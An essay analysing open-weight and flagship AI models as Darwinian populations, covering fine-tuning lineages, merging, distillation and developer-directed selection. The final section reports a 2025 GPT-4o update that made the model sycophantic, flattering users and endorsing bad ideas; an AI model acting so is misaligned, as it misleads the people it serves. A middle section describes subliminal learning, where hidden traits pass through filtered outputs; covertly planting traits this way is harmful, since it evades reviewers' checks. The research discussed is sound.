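In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015), John Matthewson rejected a zero-sum definition of strong competition, under which every gain for one member means an equal loss for the others. This definition doesn't specify who loses when somebody gains. Suppose that each hill has room for 100 possums and is full. An extra survivor on Black Mountain takes a place from another possum there, and the same is true on Mount Ainslie, so the total stays at 200. The 200 possums fit the zero-sum definition even if no possum on one hill ever affects a possum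 on the other.

Matthewson replaced it with a measure based on a graph, in the mathematical sense of a set of points and the links between them. Each member is a point, and a link joins two members if reproductive success for one reduces that of the other. Each member also has a link to itself. α is then the average share of the population to which a member has links:

α = L / n²

Here n is the number of members, and L is the total number of links, with a link between two different members counted twice, once for each member. If everyone competes with everyone, L is n² and α is 1. α is 1 for each hill taken alone and 0.5 for both hills together, because each possum has links to 100 of the 200.

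An invented AI example works the same way. There are three coding models and three image models, and a model reproduces when a developer uses it as the starting point for a new one. Developers who need a coding assistant choose one of the coding models, and those who need an image generator choose one of the image models. Nobody chooses between a coding model and an image model, so each model has links to three of the six, itself included. L is 18 and n² is 36, so α is 0.5. If the two groups count as separate populations, α is 1 in each.

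The measure gives a reason to draw the boundary between the groups, but it does not capture the whole pattern of competition. Sterelny had already noted that a forest tree competes with its neighbours, which compete with neighbours of their own, although trees a kilometre apart hardly affect one another. In a row of 999 trees that compete only with the trees next to them, α is about 0.003, the same as for 333 isolated clumps of three. If seeds fall close to the parent, a better variety could spread from neighbour to neighbour along the whole row, but it could never leave an isolated clump. As with O'Connor's fitness landscapes, populations with the same value can evolve quite differently.

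### Why competitors must also be alike

Even a population with an α of 1 may not be able to evolve as a unit. Imagine a mudflat where 50 birds and 50 crabs eat the same worms, with food for only 100 animals. Each extra bird or crab leaves less food for all the other birds and crabs. Suppose a mutation gives one crab stronger claws for digging up worms. Its descendants may replace the other crabs and then starve out the birds, leaving 100 crabs with strong claws.

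Among the crabs, this is ordinary evolution. A strong-clawed crab is otherwise much like the crab it replaces, so the population keeps almost everything it had and gains better claws. The next improvement, perhaps in eyesight, can then build on the last. But when a crab replaces a bird, the wings, feathers and beak all disappear at once. Neither population acquires the other's improvements. The crabs gain only the food and space the birds leave behind and, as their numbers grow, more chances of useful mutations.

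Matthewson therefore added an exchangeability requirement, drawing on the biologist Alan Templeton's work. Members are exchangeable if they could take one another's place, so that a useful trait can spread through the whole population. Queller had described α itself as exchangeability, arguing that two lineages belong to the same population only if one could displace the other. The birds and crabs show why α and exchangeability need to be separate. Crabs can displace birds but cannot take over their way of life, and a trait that helps crabs may be useless to birds.

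Exchangeability is also a matter of degree. In an asexual species, a useful mutation spreads only as one line of descent replaces the others, and any useful mutations in those other lines are lost. If the lines are nearly identical, the loss is small. As they diverge, the loss grows, and the replacement becomes more like one kind of animal replacing a very different kind, such as crabs replacing birds.

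The same problem could arise for the six AI models. Suppose one company owns them all and can afford to develop only six models at a time, of any kind. An extra descendant of a coding model now takes a place from an image model as easily as from another coding model, so α for the whole group rises from 0.5 to 1. The company may end up with six coding models and lose whatever the image models did well, even though a change that helps a model find errors in code may do nothing for a model that draws pictures.

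## Open-weight models and their fine-tuned descendants

The invented coding and image models have real counterparts with well-recorded ancestry. Many developers publish the weights of their AI models, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. The main place to publish them is Hugging Face's website, which hosted 2,556,240 models in February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026).

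The members of this population are published models, and a model reproduces when someone builds another from its weights. Researchers have mostly studied these models for other purposes, such as checking who built what, so any placement of the population on Godfrey-Smith's scales is an inference from their evidence.

### What a descendant inherits

Full fine-tuning starts with a copy of all the parent's weights and then adjusts them, usually by a little. A cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a formula that amounts to this:

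W = W₀ + cBA

W₀ is a grid of the parent's weights, c is a constant, and B and A are two narrow grids whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At a rank of 8, meaning B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, B and A together contain only 64,000. A developer can publish just B and A, as an adapter that users add to their own copy of the parent.

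Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same. Storing each weight in 4 bits makes the file much smaller but allows only 16 values per weight. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights.

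*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) uses an angle to measure how far apart these steps leave the weights of two models. The angle is 0 if the models differ only in ways that cannot affect their outputs, such as the order of certain parts, and close to 1.57 radians (a right angle) if they are unrelated.

| Pair of models | Median distance | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.020 | 1 |
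| Parent and fine-tuned child | 0.141 | 59 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 | 32 |
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.258 | 1 |
| Parent and child after continued pretraining | 1.441 | 9 |
| Teacher and distilled student | 1.568 | 4 |
| Independent models from different developers | 1.568 | 2,625 |

In the one pair tested, rounding to 4 bits moved the weights further than fine-tuning typically does, although only fine-tuning is supposed to change the model. Continued pretraining, which resumes the long initial training, often on a lot of new text, leaves little resemblance to the original model that this measure can detect. Student models trained by distillation are as far from their teachers as unrelated models are from each other.

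### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the ancestry of about 1.86 million models, using a snapshot of everything public on Hugging Face. They collected each model's metadata (a short structured record of its licence, task, languages and so on) and, if it had one, its model card (a page of documentation).

Developers can tag a model with the name of its parent and the method they used to derive it. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite has 18 children, 5 of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both are fine-tuned.

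To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues kept only the fine-tuning links, which gave 191,072 pairs of parent and child. They left out quantized models and adapters, which are much less likely to have offspring, and merged models, which have several parents and so don't fit in a family tree. Of the children, 40,922 (21 per cent) also had a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6 per cent) had a great-grandparent. When other kinds of derivation were included, a few lines ran to nearly 40 generations, but most fine-tuning lines stop after one step. This leaves little opportunity for selection to build one improvement on another.

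Laufer and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing the terms in their metadata. TF-IDF, a standard method, turns each model's metadata record into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gives less weight to terms that appear in many records. The similarity of two records is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they have no terms in common and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions. The 500 children of one parent would form 124,750 pairs of siblings, and the whole dataset has almost 120 million pairs, so they estimated average similarities from samples.

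Members of the same family were much more alike than models chosen at random. Siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern with two other ways of comparing text, and with model cards instead of metadata.

### How siblings can be closer than parent and child

Random mutation would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three of them at random. Each child still shares seven traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about five, because they have usually changed different traits. If every child instead changes the same three traits in the same way, each shares seven with its parent and all ten with its siblings.

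Directed change is not enough by itself, because it also has to be fast. Suppose that a fraction m of children change a trait, independently and always to the same new value. The chances of agreement are then:

parent and child: 1 − m

two siblings: (1 − m)² + m²

Siblings agree with each other more often than with their parent only if a child differs from its parent more than half the time. Laufer and colleagues found that licences changed in 15 per cent of cases. If that rate applied in every family, parent and child would have the same licence 85 per cent of the time, and siblings at most 74.5 per cent. Licences can therefore contribute to the greater similarity between siblings only if some families change them much more often than others. Otherwise, that similarity must come from other parts of the metadata.

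The direction of change is clear, though. Laufer and colleagues could arrange 20 common licences in an order that 84 per cent of licence changes followed. Companies' own licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, tended to be replaced by permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. A similar ordering of tasks matched 95 per cent of task changes. Descendants also listed fewer languages, usually keeping English, and had model cards about half as long as their parents'.

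Some of this directed variation may affect only the labels. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, even if the model still writes good French. The metadata also includes the name of a model's parent. Siblings share that entry by definition and their parent lacks it, so including it in the comparison makes siblings look more alike, however their weights have changed.

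Ritch's comparison of the weights themselves gives the opposite result. It used 165 trios, each consisting of an ancestor and two descendants on different branches. In 74.5 per cent of the trios, the two descendants were further from each other than either was from their ancestor. In a second set of 450 trios, the figure was 79.1 per cent. We would expect this if developers changed the weights independently. With so many weights, two independent changes are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem two children that are each 0.14 from their parent will be about 0.20 from each other.

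This population looks much like an asexual species with ordinary mutation if we consider only the models' weights. The finding about siblings mainly shows that developers describe their models, and perhaps use them, in similar ways. Fine-tuning could still have directed effects on behaviour, since two developers who both want models that are better at mathematics may produce similar abilities through different changes to the weights.

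The recorded ancestry is mostly right. Ritch checked 101 listed parents and found two that looked unrelated to their supposed children. In several other cases, a close relative was a better match than the listed parent. For example, eight models listed as children of Qwen3-1.7B were almost identical to the base model it descends from, so they are probably siblings of Qwen3-1.7B.

### Merging and gene transfer

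Fine-tuning passes traits from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. Traits can also pass between members of the same generation (horizontal transmission) or from older members other than the parents (oblique transmission). Boudry and Friederich argue that developers share improvements so freely that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

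This is plausible if selection works by letting some lineages outgrow others. When every developer adopts a good idea at once, the lineage where it first appeared gains little advantage, and that lineage's other useful traits do not spread with the idea.

Boudry and Friederich concede that gene transfer is especially common among prokaryotes (bacteria and their relatives), which evolve by natural selection. A bacterium that acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance keeps nearly all of its other genes and passes on the new one with them, so selection can favour the gene in its new host. Horizontal transmission therefore disrupts cumulative selection least when it moves small, intact pieces and leaves the rest of the recipient unchanged.

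How much merging dilutes the changes made by fine-tuning depends on the method. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in a base model, 1.04 in a version trained for mathematics and 0.98 in a version trained for French. Averaging the two versions gives 1.01, which keeps only half of each change. Another method, task arithmetic, can add both changes to the base model in full, giving 1.02. This is closer to gene transfer, although changes that work well separately may interfere with each other.

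Both methods need models whose weights correspond, so they work mainly between relatives. Developers can also join very different models as separate parts. The recorded parents of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for instance, include an image-processing model from Google and a Qwen language model.

So far, merging has only slightly disrupted the branching pattern of model descent, even though some developers now use automated search to merge models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that merged models received 1.3 per cent of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8 per cent in 2023. Ritch tested how well the distances between related models fit a branching tree. On a scale where 0 is a perfect fit, the average within documented families was 0.032.

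### Traits that pass through outputs

Distillation is harder to trace, because it does not bring the student's weights any closer to the teacher's. The teacher and student often come from different model families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, has weights descended from Alibaba's Qwen models but learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

A model's behaviour alone is an uncertain guide to its descent. *LLM DNA* (2025) used behaviour to build a family tree that generally matches the known history of language models. But when Ritch tested an output-based measure, it placed independently trained models from the same developer closer together than models from different developers, even though the models' weights showed no relationship in either case.

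Developers usually distil a model to pass on a skill that its outputs display. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that outputs can also pass on traits they do not display, and called this subliminal learning. In the version that Nief and colleagues describe, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. A student that starts from the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

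Cloud and colleagues found that this largely fails when the teacher and student have different base models. Their mathematical explanation is that if both start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

In later experiments, kinship between teacher and student still mattered but was not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent passed this test, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two started from the same random weights but saw their training data in a different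 order, 47 per cent passed, and the typical rise was 6 points. When both the starting weights and the order differed, 19 per cent passed, and the typical rise was less than 1 point.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model were trained on the same million sequences of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another family, OLMo. It is still disputed whether transfer between unrelated models is weak or absent.

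Skills can also pass from one model to another through unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered questions unrelated to counting letters. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

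Inheritance through subliminal learning is unreliable, even between closely related models. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13 per cent without any instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, although Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model by training all the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

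Distillation therefore spreads visible skills between lineages more readily than hidden traits. A developer can teach almost any capable model to imitate another's mathematical reasoning, but a quirk that does not show in the training text will mostly stay within the original model's family.

### Quality, publishers and visibility

Downloads are concentrated in a few models. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model. They found that 2,875 models accounted for about half of the total. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015 per cent of models receive 95 per cent of downloads. That would be about 30 models out of two million, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Longpre and colleagues' figure is safer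 because they explain their counting in more detail.

The most downloaded models do not necessarily have the most offspring. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Descendants are also concentrated in a few model families. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

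Kahana and colleagues tested whether popular models are popular because they are better. They gave 2,500 questions to more than 2,000 models from four family trees, comparing models only with others in the same tree so that all needed the same compute to run. In every tree, they found little-used models that beat the popular ones. One of these, a descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 96.0 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 83.2 per cent for the best popular version.

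Some of the smaller differences may be luck, such as the 0.8-point lead of the best overall model in one Qwen tree. A score based on 2,500 questions can easily be wrong by a point, and the best of several hundred scores has probably benefited from chance. But luck cannot explain a 14-point lead in the Mistral 7B tree.

Popularity is still strongly related to quality. Across all the questions in the Llama tree, a randomly chosen model averaged 60.1 per cent, the best official version 71.3 and the best model overall 74.7. The official version ranked about 41st out of several hundred. Users who choose it avoid many bad models but miss some better ones.

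Users may miss the hidden gems because more than 90 per cent of them had no documentation of the tasks they were good at. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and software. They trained a program to predict popularity from such features, along with file structure and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program would rank them correctly 86 per cent of the time, although none of these features measured how well the models performed.

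This does not show that a longer card makes a model popular, because large companies tend to write better documentation and build better models. But visibility probably reinforces itself, since users can sort models by downloads or likes. Some downloads involve no choice. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular program for running models that automatically downloads one small, old model whenever its developers test their code.

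How many descendants a model has also depends on when it is released. Mistral's models accounted for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, before Llama and then Qwen overtook them. Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose the best model at the time. The same weights would have had many more descendants if released a year earlier, when their rivals were weaker.

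Publishing identical weights under a famous name and an unknown one would cleanly test S, the dependence of success on intrinsic character. Existing evidence suggests that the famous copy would be much more successful, but that a famous name could not keep a bad model popular for long. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, fell from a peak of 37 per cent in January to zero by August, though the figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month.

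### Scores on the five parameters

The fidelity of inheritance (H) is high for weights that pass through fine-tuning, adapters or light compression. It is low for weights after long retraining and for hidden traits that pass only through outputs. High fidelity has had less effect than it might have because so few lineages last several generations.

**V is high.** There are millions of models, and their quality varies widely even within one family. Developers also keep adding new variants, so variation does not depend on copying errors.

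**C is high for behaviour and low for popularity**, so a single score would have to be intermediate. When Ritch added random noise to a model's weights, its next-word predictions changed smoothly as the noise increased. But the hidden gems show that a small improvement in behaviour often brings no extra descendants, while a slight lead among the best-known models can bring thousands.

**S is intermediate.** Capability and size are properties of the weights themselves, and they do much to determine which models have a chance of success. Among models that are good enough, the publisher's reputation, the release date and the documentation also affect which ones succeed. A fine-tuned child inherits most of its parent's weights but seldom has the same publisher, and its model card is usually shorter. It therefore lacks much of what made its parent successful.

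**α is intermediate overall, and higher among models of similar size and purpose.** Developers normally build each project on a single base, so a new Qwen derivative can mean one fewer for Llama. But copying a file does not use up the original, and the whole population has been growing quickly. Llama models averaged about 25 million downloads a month in the six months after Qwen overtook them, up from about 15 million over the previous 22 months, though a change in how Lambert and Brand filtered the data may explain part of the increase. They report only shares for derivatives, so their data do not show whether the number of new Llama derivatives per year has fallen.

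Exchangeability is also limited. An adapter trained for Llama does not fit Qwen, because the two models' weights do not correspond. Developers who switch families can reuse their training data, but they have to train the new model themselves, and they cannot transfer any improvement that they have only as weights.

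## Successive flagship models from one developer

A fine-tuned Qwen model starts as a copy of its parent's weights. Successive flagships, the most capable general-purpose models a developer sells, may share no weights, even if names such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 suggest a similar line of descent. Whether such a series is a Darwinian population depends on what passes from each model to the next.

### What developers disclose about ancestry

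Some evidence comes from the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Enforcement of this requirement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set a common format. The summaries have an entry headed "model dependencies", where a developer can name an earlier model that the new one modifies.

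OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describe those models the same way.

Some models do have a declared parent. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for controlling robots, on Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma 4 has no parent, but later members of the Gemma 4 family derive from it. The main models in these series therefore seem to have no parent, while their variants descend from them by ordinary copying.

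Anthropic's Claude series is harder to place. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry for dependencies is "Not applicable". This probably means that the model has no parent, and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, classes it as new and not fine-tuned. But the entry is a weaker statement than OpenAI's or Google's. Neither the model's name nor Anthropic's comparison of its test results with those of Opus 4.8 shows whether it was built from an earlier model.

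AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group found none, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Outsiders cannot yet reconstruct the full ancestry of either series.

### Data, outputs, code and people

A successor with entirely new weights could still inherit its predecessor's training data, the code that processed the data, text the predecessor wrote, or the knowledge of the staff who built the earlier model.

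OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), along with images, audio and video. The web material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026. Most of that material was probably available when OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, so the two models' training data may overlap heavily, but OpenAI does not disclose by how much.

There is better evidence that outputs pass between generations. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data, meaning examples written by AI. It also used specialised models of its own and some from other companies, which it does not name. Conversations with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may also supply training data, and presumably include earlier models' replies. Anthropic likewise discloses that Claude Sonnet 5.5 learned partly from synthetic data that other models generated.

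This is inheritance by the same route as distillation, but its strength is unknown because OpenAI publishes no figure for the share of GPT-6 Astra's training that came from earlier models. A few thousand examples of unusual problems would pass on much less than a large part of the curriculum would.

OpenAI's summary covers training content, so it does not mention reused code or the experience of the company's engineers. It would be surprising if a company rewrote all its training software for each model, or if its engineers forgot why the last one had failed. Both kinds of inheritance probably matter a great deal, but there is little public evidence to measure them.

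### A child built from a sequence

A thought experiment by Dennett helps to decide whether any of this counts as reproduction. He emailed it to Godfrey-Smith in 2010 and included the exchange in the symposium by Dennett and colleagues. Herb and Alice want a baby. They have their genomes sequenced, and a computer program shuffles each sequence as the body does when it makes sperm and eggs, then joins the results. A machine builds DNA to this specification, and someone puts it into a human egg, which develops into a boy called Hal.

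Dennett counted Hal as the child of Herb and Alice, although no DNA passes physically from either of them to him. Dennett would not have counted an infant who had the same genes by coincidence. Godfrey-Smith agreed about Hal, and later added that whoever provided the egg is also a parent. He compared the case to a retrovirus, whose sequence passes from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and wrote that what matters is "the re-creation of structure in a new generation".

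Dennett thought Hal practically proves that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information, since text in a computer can replace the usual molecules. Godfrey-Smith disagreed, replying that people can use an information-processing machine for a task that is not itself about information. A computer could also blend descriptions of Herb's and Alice's faces and build a robot from the result.

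Dennett gave the example of an enemy who obtains the design of a submarine. A spy might have smuggled out blueprints, sent the design by radio or memorised it. Godfrey-Smith answered that the spy might instead steal one crucial component, from which the enemy's engineers could work out the rest. The engineers would re-create the structure without receiving a coded description of it.

A flagship trained on its predecessor's answers resembles the stolen component more than it resembles Hal. OpenAI did not start GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.5's weights, and Ritch found no relationship between the weights of independently trained models, even from the same developer. But training can re-create some of the older model's behaviour from samples of it. Since Godfrey-Smith allows structure to be re-created by inference, the lack of copied weights should not rule out inheritance.

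The infant produced by coincidence shows that the parent's features must help cause the child's, not just resemble them. We can test this by imagining a different parent. If Alice had carried another version of a gene, Hal might have carried it too. But if GPT-5.5 had been unable to write French, GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly still write it, because the web is full of French that people wrote. Both models learned French from that common source, as two pupils might learn from the same textbook.

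Other traits could pass the test. Suppose GPT-5.5 laid out its proofs in an unusual way and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on thousands of those proofs. GPT-6 Astra might then use the same layout because GPT-5.5 had used it.

A model retrained from scratch therefore meets Godfrey-Smith's standard for only some traits. Hal's genome came entirely from Herb and Alice, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned from at least three named models, several unnamed ones and an enormous amount of material that no earlier GPT produced. GPT-6 Astra did inherit something from GPT-5.5, but calling GPT-5.5 its parent exaggerates the connection.

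Descent is clearer if we treat training recipes as the members of the population. A recipe is the data, code and settings used to make a model. Engineers can copy the previous recipe exactly, change parts of it and train a new model. The recipe is like a genome, and the model is like the body that grows from it. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can read a person's genome from their cells, but nobody can recover a full recipe from a model's weights.

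On this description, recipes reproduce but models do not. Godfrey-Smith holds that things that do not reproduce should not be treated as units of selection, so he would presumably not count the models as such units. Boudry and Friederich similarly observe that GPT-4 does not autonomously bring about GPT-5. Needing engineers would not by itself disqualify a model as a reproducer, since a retrovirus needs a cell to reproduce. But the cell makes new viruses from the old one's sequence, whereas OpenAI did not make GPT-6 Astra from an earlier model's weights.

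### Why ten members are too few

A flagship series has very few members, whether we count models or recipes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 28 cards for the Gemini series up to November 2026, mostly for smaller or specialised versions. A strict count can be even smaller, because two products may share one model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but different safeguards, so they arguably count once.

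Population size is not among Godfrey-Smith's five parameters, but it affects how reliably selection favours a better variant. The Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, quantifies this effect for a population of fixed size N. At each step, one member reproduces, with fitter members more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces a member chosen at random. Eventually, every member descends from one original individual.

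Suppose that one member has a new trait and is r times as fit as each of the others. The probability that its descendants take over is:

P = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If the trait makes no difference, r is 1 and the probability is simply 1/N, because every member has the same chance. The effect of a 5 per cent advantage or disadvantage depends heavily on N:

| Population size | Neutral variant | 5 per cent fitter | 5 per cent less fit |
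|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.048 | practically 0 |

In a population of ten, the fitter variant is only slightly more likely to take over than a neutral one, and the harmful variant only slightly less likely. In a population of a thousand, the fitter variant is about 48 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful variant has almost no chance.

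A new variant is easy to lose because it starts as a single copy. Each time the number of copies changes, it rises or falls by one, and a 5 per cent advantage makes the odds of a rise only 1.05 to 1. The variant therefore has a 49 per cent chance of disappearing at the first change. In a population of ten, a small advantage has little room to add up before the variant disappears or spreads to every member by chance.

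Developers choose their flagships deliberately. If a company's tests can reliably detect a 5 per cent improvement, it can adopt the improvement almost every time. The Moran figures describe what a small population could achieve without such judgement, and so indicate how much depends on the developer's choices. Chance still matters when the tests are noisy, or when a good model fails because a rival releases a better one the same week.

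A developer may also train many experimental models that it never releases. Counting them would make the population considerably larger, but companies do not publish complete lists of them.

### Directed variation and directed selection

Boudry and Friederich treat the guiding role of engineers as another dimension of Godfrey-Smith's space, directedness. They apply it separately to how variants arise and how variants are selected.

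People can direct variation, selection, both or neither. In a wild population of bacteria, they direct neither. A traditional dog breeder directs only selection, because he or she can choose which puppies will have offspring but not which mutations occur. If a genetically engineered plant escapes from a field, people directed the original change, but weather, insects and rival plants determine whether it spreads. Engineers direct both variation and selection in flagship models.

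Directed variation makes large leaps easier. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aircraft, whose designers relied partly on trial and error and partly on an understanding of aerodynamics. Similarly, an AI developer can replace a whole training method because its engineers expect the new one to work better.

Boudry and Friederich think directed selection matters more than how variation is produced. Even if variants arise at random, an intelligent selector can decide what the population becomes better at. They therefore regard current AI as domesticated.

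Separating the two kinds of direction is useful because they change what selection explains in different ways. A breeder's choices still build a new kind of dog over many generations from mutations nobody planned, but selection does little to explain the origin of a feature an engineer designed.

Directedness differs in kind from the other parameters because H and V describe the population itself, while directedness partly describes the people around it. A single score also leaves out how well those people understand their work and whether they have the right goal. For example, an engineer who directs every change can still make the model worse if their theory is poor.

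### How much faster is directed adaptation?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to quantify the difference that direction can make to evolution. The model compares Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they have learned, and with agent-directed evolution, in which individuals also generate and test variants of themselves.

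In the model, every individual in a large population must choose action A or action B. In each generation, A succeeds with probability p, and otherwise B does. Everyone who chose the successful action has the same number of offspring, and everyone else has none. The only inherited trait is f, an individual's probability of choosing A.

The population grows fastest in the long run if f equals p. If everyone always chose A, the first generation in which B succeeded would be the last. Lo and Zhao measure how far a population falls short of the best possible growth with a quantity they call growth regret:

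regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is zero when f equals p. Close to that point, doubling the distance between them roughly quadruples the regret.

In the paper's main example, the environment changes so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Only one individual in 10,000 already has an f of 0.6, and the rest have an f of 0.4. The regret is 0.081, so the population grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could.

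Under Darwinian evolution, no individual's f changes, so the population can adapt only as the rare type outgrows the common one. Reducing the regret to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 145 generations. The rare type, growing at its typical rate, takes about 114 of those generations to reach half of the population.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the common type also learns, and each generation closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between its f and 0.6. This takes about 22 generations. Under agent-directed evolution, each generation first tries a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and then learns as before, which reduces the time to 6.2 generations. With ten variants to choose from, the time falls to 3.9 generations, but each extra variant helps less because none can close more than half of the gap.

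This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough. In this example, learning outpaces natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. When it closes 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, compared with 145 for selection without learning.

Agent-directed evolution beats Lamarckian evolution in the model partly because it is defined to include the same learning plus a search in which every variant moves in the right direction. Real changes to a flagship often improve one ability and damage another. The model also leaves out mutation, so its Darwinian population can never produce the better behaviour if no member starts with it. Because the model has only one trait, on a smooth scale, it can show how quickly populations reach a known optimum but not how a new ability arises.

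Fewer generations do not always take less time. Six generations of bacteria that divide every 20 minutes take two hours, while six generations of flagship models may take years.

Of these mechanisms, a flagship series most resembles the agent-directed one, with the developer in place of the agent. Lo and Zhao's individuals choose how many variants to try, whereas a company's staff and budget determine the number for GPT or Claude. In both cases an outside evaluator chooses the best variant, which raises the question of what happens if the evaluator is wrong.

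Lo and Zhao show that the agents then adapt just as quickly, but to the wrong target. Suppose the best value of f is 0.6 but the evaluator favours values close to 0.7. The agents start at 0.4 and move past 0.6 on their way to 0.7. Their scores keep improving after they pass 0.6, but their true regret rises again and settles at about 28 per cent of its starting value. Testing more variants only makes them reach 0.7 sooner.

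In the model, the population eventually recovers because the rare type that always had the right behaviour keeps leaving more offspring. The smaller the evaluator's error, the smaller this advantage and the slower the recovery. A single company's series may have no correctly adapted line, in which case the correction has to come from users, competitors or the company itself reconsidering.

### Users and the fate of GPT-4o

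Something similar happened to OpenAI in 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April it released an update that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

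Users therefore helped both to produce the flattering variant of GPT-4o, through their ratings of individual answers, and to remove it, through their complaints about its general behaviour. OpenAI directed both the change and its reversal, but at first it selected for something it did not want. The episode fits Lo and Zhao's result about wrong targets, though one case cannot confirm the speeds in their model.

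When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model's warmer manner or had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

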